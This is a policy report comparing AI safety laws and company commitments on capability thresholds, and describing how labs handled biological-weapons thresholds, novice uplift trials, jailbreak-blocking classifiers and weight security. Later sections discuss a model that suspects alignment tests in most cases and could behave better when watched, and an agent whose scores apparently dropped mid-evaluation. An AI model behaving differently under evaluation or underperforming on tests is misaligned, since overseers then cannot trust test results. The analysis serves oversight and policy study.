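In 2023, advocates of if-then commitments hoped that companies would develop practical tests and safeguards, which governments would then make compulsory. Over the next three years, several governments passed laws on the most capable AI models. But most of these laws apply to developers based on how much computation they used or how much money they earned, and mainly require them to publish and follow their own safety policies.

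These measures can be compared with an if-then commitment by what triggers them, whether that trigger is a test of what a model can do, whether they fix the response in advance, and whether they can stop a company from developing or releasing a model. Under a law built on Karnofsky's weapons example, a test result would trigger a requirement for specific safeguards, and the law would forbid release until they were ready.

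| Measure | Status, early December 2026 | Trigger | Capability test? | Response fixed in advance? | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No | Yes: report to the government | No |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | No | Partly: safety plan, audits, "reasonable care" | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
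| EU AI Act | In force | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Partly | Partly: assess and reduce risks | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Risk tiers that each company defines | Yes | Partly: the company writes it | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; $500 million in revenue for the main duties | No | Yes: publish a policy, follow it, report incidents | Only if the company's policy says so |
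| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | As in SB 53 | No | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| US executive order, June 2026 | In force, voluntary for companies | Classified tests of cyber abilities | Yes | Partly: early government access | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Signed, voluntary | None; it covers the companies that signed | No | Yes: controls and audits | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in Congress | Computation and spending; an official's finding for emergency orders | Not necessarily | Partly | Yes |

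### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 described the models it covered partly by what they could do. Its examples included making it much easier for non-experts to build biological or chemical weapons, and evading human control through deception. This was close to a capability threshold, but the government had no agreed test for such abilities. Until the Commerce Department set better technical conditions, the order therefore required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

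Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, protection of model weights and safety test results. The order gave officials no new power to delay a model that did badly on those tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept the 10<sup>26</sup> figure, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

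### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill's first version was closer to an if-then commitment than any American law that followed. It required developers to consider, before training a very large model, whether they could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", with a margin for safety and for later improvements to the model. Developers that could do so were exempt from most of the bill's duties. Others had to take precautions, and to hold off training if an unreasonable risk remained.

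The bill no longer had this structure when it passed. Anthropic, which had its own conditional policy, was among the companies that asked legislators to rely more on liability for actual catastrophes and less on enforcement before any harm occurred.

The final bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer then had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a disaster, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and could not release it if that risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance every year. Developers also had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if their models caused harm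 or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected to a threshold based on cost and computation because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

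Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wrote that a state law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he could not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Newsom did not ask for an if-then rule, though one might seem to meet this objection because it imposes safeguards only once a test provides evidence of danger. His point about high-risk settings suggests regulating how people use AI, and his request for more evidence suggests studying the risks before setting any threshold. Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener said that the industry's voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from American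 policymakers.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed the most advanced models available. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the company can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model that is equally capable or influential. Companies must evaluate models under these rules, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

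The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable or what a company should do after a worrying test result. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that addresses both. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that refuse, as Meta did, must show another way that they comply with the Act.

Under the Code, a company must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It must define the tiers by capability, though it may also use other measures, such as estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must lie above what the model can currently do. The company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will reach the next one. It must also set criteria for when the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for the limits of its tests.

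Suppose a company defines a tier for models that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and tests suggest that its new model has reached that tier. The company must then apply its safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It may continue developing or release the model only if it finds that risk acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk further, restrict the model, or keep it off the market.

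The Code has all three parts of an if-then commitment: a capability threshold, safeguards, and a delay if the safeguards are inadequate. Its main weakness is that each company chooses its own tiers and decides what risk it will accept. The Code sets no probability or amount of harm at which every company must stop.

The Act also lets the Commission demand information and evaluate a model itself, so the company is not the only judge. The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies' duties began in August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them.

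### SB 53 and the laws that copied it

A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> figure he had criticised. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on companies that develop models above that threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law does not require anyone to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

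A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model may have crossed a threshold, and how it reviews those safeguards before release or extensive internal use. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally. It must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for how much they must do.

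The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The $1 billion threshold is a hundredth of the $100 billion that Karnofsky suggested for a nontrivial risk. The definition determines which risks a company must address in its framework, but the law does not specify how likely such a disaster must be before the company has to act.

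If a company's framework includes a promise to stop, SB 53 can make that promise enforceable. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and a company may not make materially false statements about its compliance. But the company can change its framework at any time, including by raising a threshold it finds inconvenient, provided it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

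A company can also write a separate document to comply with the law. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher objects that Anthropic did this shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. She writes that its Frontier Compliance Framework defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Anthropic says it meets the new legal requirements through public documentation that includes this framework. Commitments are much harder for the state to enforce when they aren't in the document a company files for compliance.

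New York came closer to a rule that could stop a release. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows SB 53. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

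Illinois added regular outside audits when it passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, the audits begin a year later, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether a company followed its own standards. They could therefore catch a company that ignores its threshold, but not one that sets the threshold too high.

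### The White House's order and Accord

The US federal government adopted a capability threshold in June 2026 but made developers' response to it voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The agencies would also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers of such models can choose to give the government access before release.

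The final order cut the government's maximum period of access to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The order also makes clear that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. A company could therefore train a model that crossed the threshold, decline to share it with the government and put it on sale.

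Outsiders could not easily judge the arrangement either. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised a coalition letter urging the White House to publish the framework behind it and objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to leading models. Secrecy makes sense for some tests, since publishing what a model must do to count as dangerous could help attackers or let developers train for the test. But the public cannot tell whether a company has responded properly to a threshold if nobody outside government and industry knows what the threshold is.

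On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls must monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including in biosecurity and cybersecurity, and keep models from breaking into computer systems. The Accord sets no capability level at which a company must do more or pause.

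Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The Accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as accepting that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

The White House met the companies on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for the controls and will aim to have their board committees review compliance. If they meet the dates, more people inside and outside each company will be looking for problems,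 but each company will still decide what to do about the problems they find.

### Why lawmakers chose computation, revenue and publication

Developers can forecast how much computation they will use, so with a compute threshold they know before training starts whether a law will apply. Under California's SB 53, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

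A capability threshold would do badly on the first two counts. Someone would also have to write the tests, decide how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities, and rule on unclear results. If a ruling could ban a model's release, companies would have good reason to dispute it in court. Revenue is much easier to establish, and a revenue threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance.

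A duty to publish also doesn't require a new testing agency. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. Under SB 53, reports instead go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which can collect and review them without being able to run weapons evaluations itself.

Finally, lawmakers could require publication without asking leading companies to do much that was new. The legislature noted in SB 53's opening findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Gallagher thinks lawmakers had little political choice, because passing anything meant building on the industry's existing approach. Similarly, in Congress in 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo said that disclosure and outside auditing had support from both large developers and safety advocates, according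 to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

This choice can also be defended on its merits. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to identify the best standards. Publication can also provide some of the evidence that Newsom wanted. A state that receives incident reports and risk summaries for several years will be better placed to write a capability threshold than California was in 2024. That helps only if the danger develops slowly enough for legislators to use what they learn.

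### What these triggers miss

Computation becomes a worse guide to danger as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. If a model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2024, three times California's threshold, an equally capable model would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026, a third of the threshold. The European presumption would still cover both.

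Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Those models therefore fell below California's threshold.

Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a "frontier developer" even if its newest models fall below it. Compute used for later fine-tuning and other modifications also counts, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work into stages. But a developer has to cover a model in its framework and publish a report at the model's release only if that model is above the threshold. Both requirements could therefore apply to an older, weaker and less efficient model but not to the company's strongest one.

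A training threshold also leaves out the computation that a company or customer uses to run a model. Many models do better when they can work on a problem for longer, and several copies may solve a problem that one would not. Under a revenue threshold, a company with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell may be able to train a dangerous model while avoiding California's main duties.

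Regulators could respond by lowering the thresholds. California's technology department makes its first recommendations by January 2027, but the legislature would have to act on them. The main bill on catastrophic risk in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from July says a Commerce Department official could *increase* the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but it mentions no power to lower them. Raising the thresholds would be useful if ordinary companies began training very large but harmless models, but it would not address strong models that take less computation.

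The penalties are also small for the largest companies. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion. The maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation would be 0.005 percent of that, while the maximum European fine would be about $600 million. Multiple violations would cost more, and a finding that a company misled the public could damage it in other ways. But a company facing an expensive delay might still find it cheaper to pay California's penalty than to comply.

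### Federal attempts to override the states

State AI laws remained in force in early December 2026, despite more than a year of federal efforts to override them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funds. In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules could override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute.

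Federal pressure has still affected what states pass. Utah's HB 286 would have required developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to meet duties similar to California's. Its sponsor, like the president, was a Republican. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, but the White House told the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

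In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a broad draft bill in June that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The two sponsors then put the draft's rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July.

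That version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and might proceed without Obernolte. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Trump could veto whatever they pass.

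The FRONTIER Act would also give the federal government the power to stop a model, which no American law now does. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers, who would have 72 hours to refer such a case to the secretary. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

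This bill's trigger is an official's finding, which may or may not rest on a capability evaluation. The government could therefore act on evidence that nobody anticipated, such as an unusual incident. But a developer would not know in advance which result would stop its work, and a secretary who did not want to act could wait. If-then commitments were meant to prevent such delays by settling the response before anyone had a model at stake.

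### Whether any law contains an if-then commitment

In the discussion of Anthropic's revised policy in early 2026, Oliver Habryka said he had seen no movement towards if-then commitments in state or federal law. He had concluded from conversations with people in policy that nobody had worked out how to connect a capability evaluation to a policy-making body, which he understood to be the central idea. He saw more progress on direct regulation, citing the liability provisions of SB 1047, proposals to halt data centre construction, and the EU AI Act. He thought the Act was closer to direct regulation because it imposes duties on every frontier developer as soon as it takes effect.

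Habryka made an exception for compute thresholds, the only thresholds he thought ever had much chance of becoming policy. But he didn't count them as a success for if-then commitments. He remembered advocates presenting capability-based rules as the alternative to compute thresholds, which they expected to be too restrictive to win support.

Karnofsky replied that SB 53 and the EU Code had "significant elements" of what the advocates wanted, which was for companies to adopt scaling policies and governments to build on them. He thought the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities and responding with suitable safeguards had changed how companies behaved and made further policies possible. He saw little progress from attempts to slow AI down directly.

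Habryka and Karnofsky were partly addressing different questions. SB 53 supports Habryka on what triggers the law, since the state tests only computation and revenue, and Karnofsky on what companies must write in the required documents, which have to cover capability thresholds and the safeguards that follow. But a company could comply without ever promising to stop, so the law does not require the delay that gives an if-then commitment most of its force.

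The EU Code supports Karnofsky's position more strongly. As Habryka's description implies, the amount of computation usually determines whether the Act's strictest rules apply to a company, but a signatory must then use capability-based tiers to decide whether it can proceed. The Commission can check that decision, which connects capability evaluations to a government body even though companies still set the thresholds.

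Trump's order of June 2026 came too late for either man to cite. It shows that a government can set a capability threshold, at least for cyber abilities, but it doesn't require any response when a model reaches that threshold. Europe has a response that can stop a model, but it lets each company set its own threshold. No government in this comparison has set its own capability threshold and also required safeguards and a halt until they are ready.

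One pending bill would come close to an if-then commitment, but it would also impose the immediate pause that such commitments were meant to avoid. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. It would also bar the release of superintelligence, which it defines partly by capabilities such as speeding up AI research and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). To enforce that part of the ban, officials would need some way to test for those capabilities.

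## What happened when models approached the thresholds

In the spring and summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models that came close to their thresholds for help with biological weapons. The if-then commitments advocated in 2023 depended on tests that could detect when a model crossed such a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stronger safeguards, and Google recorded a possible early warning, but none of the three announced that a test had shown that its model crossed the threshold.

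### Claude Opus 4

In early 2025 Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 far enough below its weapons threshold to stay under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. But the model had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards to its next top model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready in time, and it expected the first version of the safeguards to need repairs.

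Anthropic released its next top model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. As Anthropic said in its announcement, it could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it had not shown that the model did. It released Opus 4 with the new safeguards, left the weaker Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, and said it might remove the safeguards if further testing put Opus 4 below the threshold.

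Anthropic described its decision to release Opus 4 with new safeguards as proactive, but its October 2024 policy already put the burden of proof on the company. If the policy had instead required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with the old safeguards. Because the new safeguards were ready when the model was, the company did not have to act on its promise to pause.

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports eight to ten people per group and lists no comparable trial for the six other developers it reviewed.

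People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average. Those with Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times the internet score. Anthropic had set its ASL-3 threshold for this test at 2.8 times the internet score, which works out at 70 percent, so Opus 4 fell short. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the Opus 4 score a margin of 13 percentage points either way, a range of 50 to 76 percent. The groups were too small for the trial to show whether the model was above or below the threshold.

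The other evidence was just as hard to interpret. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Deloitte staff who questioned the model over three days thought that it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but that it still made errors that would stop many attackers.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reached a similar position in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as "high" in biology and chemistry, the rating for a model that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. But its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it argued that several small improvements could together take a model over it.

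This argument addresses a weakness in comparing each new model only with an older one already judged safe. If every model is only slightly better than the last, the developer may never notice that a model has crossed the threshold.

In OpenAI's tests, the agent scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates on questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures. It beat most individual experts, but not their consensus, on questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that a beginner would still need practical skills and judgement. Its mistakes could set back even a partly experienced user by months.

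The agent apparently changed while SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was evaluating it. It stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It then scored worse on two sets of questions than o3, an older OpenAI model. SecureBio noticed the change, but a tester who missed it would have underestimated the agent's abilities.

Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. In August, OpenAI gave the same reason, in nearly the same words, for treating GPT-5 as "high".

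Google's finding was more tentative. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released that August, may have reached the company's "early warning alert threshold" for help with weapons. Google defines an alert threshold as a result showing that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. Almost a year later, a Google DeepMind vice president said the company's models had still not reached that level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). She added that, without appropriate safeguards, Google would not launch a model that was reaching it.

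Google's warning may have come early, as a safety buffer is meant to ensure. Or Google may have required stronger evidence than its two competitors before saying that a model had reached the level. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the three companies define their thresholds differently and use different tests. Google couldn't settle the question by estimating the risk directly, either. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, it called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because it lacked historical and empirical data.

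### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic later called this situation the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Karnofsky had predicted in 2024 that easy tests would stop being informative once models improved, and this happened about a year later.

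A multiple-choice test of practical virology became less useful as models improved. Human experts average 22 percent on it. By February 2026, Anthropic's best scores were 48 percent for a model under ASL-3 safeguards and 40 percent for a model under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. Because both scores far exceed the experts' average, beating the experts no longer distinguishes the models that Anthropic considers safe under ASL-2 from those it doesn't. The company now reports the scores only to show the trend.

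Harder tests can still separate the models. On two long virology exercises, Anthropic's stronger models scored about 0.9, above the 0.8 it had set as the ASL-3 threshold, and its weaker ones scored below it. Even so, the company said in its February 2026 report that it had significant uncertainty about the real risk from Opus 4 and later models. It gave three reasons:

- It does not know how skilled a real attacker would be.
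- Experts disagree about how much laboratory work depends on skills that people learn only by doing it.
- Testers must use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

Better models do not remove any of these uncertainties. A higher score on a substitute task does not show how well that task represents the real one.

The precautionary rule may also prolong the ambiguity. After May 2025, Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards for every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's. It reserved its expensive trials with human participants for weaker models, where the result could still change which safeguards applied. The February 2026 report therefore uses trial results from Opus 4 to help describe Opus 4.6, then the company's strongest model. This makes sense for a company deciding how to protect its products, but people outside it would have learned most from a trial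 of the strongest model.

The same difficulty has since arisen with Anthropic's next biological threshold, which concerns help for well-resourced teams trying to develop new weapons. In 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold. In an outside review, MCNAIR objected that this conclusion depended mostly on judgements of the model's advice by a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three on chemical weapons. Small panels are more worrying when a company has strong reasons not to declare a threshold crossed.

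### The laboratory trial

The obvious way to resolve the ambiguity was to watch people use AI in a real laboratory. Anthropic tried this in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic tasks. It saw no sign that Claude helped, but the group without Claude did surprisingly well, which suggested that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many had assumed. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

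The research nonprofit Active Site ran that trial from June to August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups had four hours of training in how to use such models. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, with equipment and materials but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

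The main measure was whether a participant completed all three of the core tasks. Four people with AI did so, and five without it.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The tasks were much harder than almost anyone had expected, and so few people finished them that the trial could not measure the effect precisely. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

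Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In the core task that most people completed, 69 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. This result makes a very large average effect unlikely but is consistent with no effect.

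The trial may have understated the help a determined attacker could get. Participants could work only four hours a day and could not study at home, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and did not require participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

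*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reported a contrasting result from a different kind of study, which tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Novices with AI did better than those with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. Both findings can be true, since a model may supply knowledge that a beginner cannot yet put into practice. But people could cite the two studies to support opposite answers about whether the models were dangerous.

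### Results that arrive too late

By the time the laboratory results appeared, on 18 February 2026, Opus 4 was nine months old and Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6. Four major new models were released while the trial was still running, according to an essay that one of its authors wrote for METR (2026). The trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and more than a year of work by a team of four, but a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

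Later evidence suggests that the delay mattered. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for the core task in which the AI group had done slightly worse. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in that group had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them had succeeded, so hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had started from a plan that could work, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded. Much of the failure may therefore have come from bad advice rather than poor hands-on skill.

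Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants in 2025, so a repeat of the trial with newer models could well show a larger effect. Their analysis came out in November 2026, almost 15 months after the last participant finished the laboratory work, and the models it covers will soon be out of date too.

The METR essay proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models at once, and using the results to check the quick tests that companies run on each release. Finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than funding. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known set of biology questions cost, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

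With a trial every six months, a company might sell a dangerous model for months before anyone found out. The essay describes this as tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards. Neither condition helps with a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take it back.

Trials can at least narrow disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. They also said that if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely. Capability thresholds were supposed to provide this kind of agreement about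 what a result would mean before the result was known.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests for dangers such as deception or sabotage also have to show what a model would choose to do. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

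This does not show that the model changed its behaviour because of the suspicion, but it weakens the evidence from good behaviour. A worst-case calculation with partly invented numbers illustrates how much. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 1 percent of real situations but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing, 1,000 tests would almost certainly reveal the harmful behaviour. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of them, only 40 could reveal it, and the chance that none would is 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 67 percent.

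A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort its scores on tests of ability, as Anthropic foresaw in 2023. A commitment that relies on those scores therefore needs separate evidence that the model was trying.

Ordinary measurement is also becoming more difficult. METR reported in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to automating AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Testers need tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability, and those tasks become longer, more expensive to write and harder to grade as models improve. Testers may also disagree about what the results mean. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it.

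### What the precaution achieved

Anthropic and OpenAI acted on their thresholds without waiting for proof that their models had reached them. Many critics in 2023 had doubted that companies would do this. Anthropic's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about weapons. The company trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's defences reliably enough for someone to get help with a long project, rather than to block every isolated fact.

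Anthropic found that the classifiers made such jailbreaks considerably harder to find, though not impossible. Outside testers found a few that might have worked, and the company says it fixed the weaknesses these revealed. By February 2026 it was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month were looking for one.

Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model. Because the weights are large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out with this limit in place, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft. The company says these controls would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim.

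Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", although the classifiers use some extra computation and sometimes block legitimate questions. By then it was applying the safeguards to four models, including its main mid-priced one. It says its policy prompted it to develop the classifiers and that some other companies have adopted similar ones. Anthropic is describing its own success, but the safeguards exist and outsiders can try to break them.

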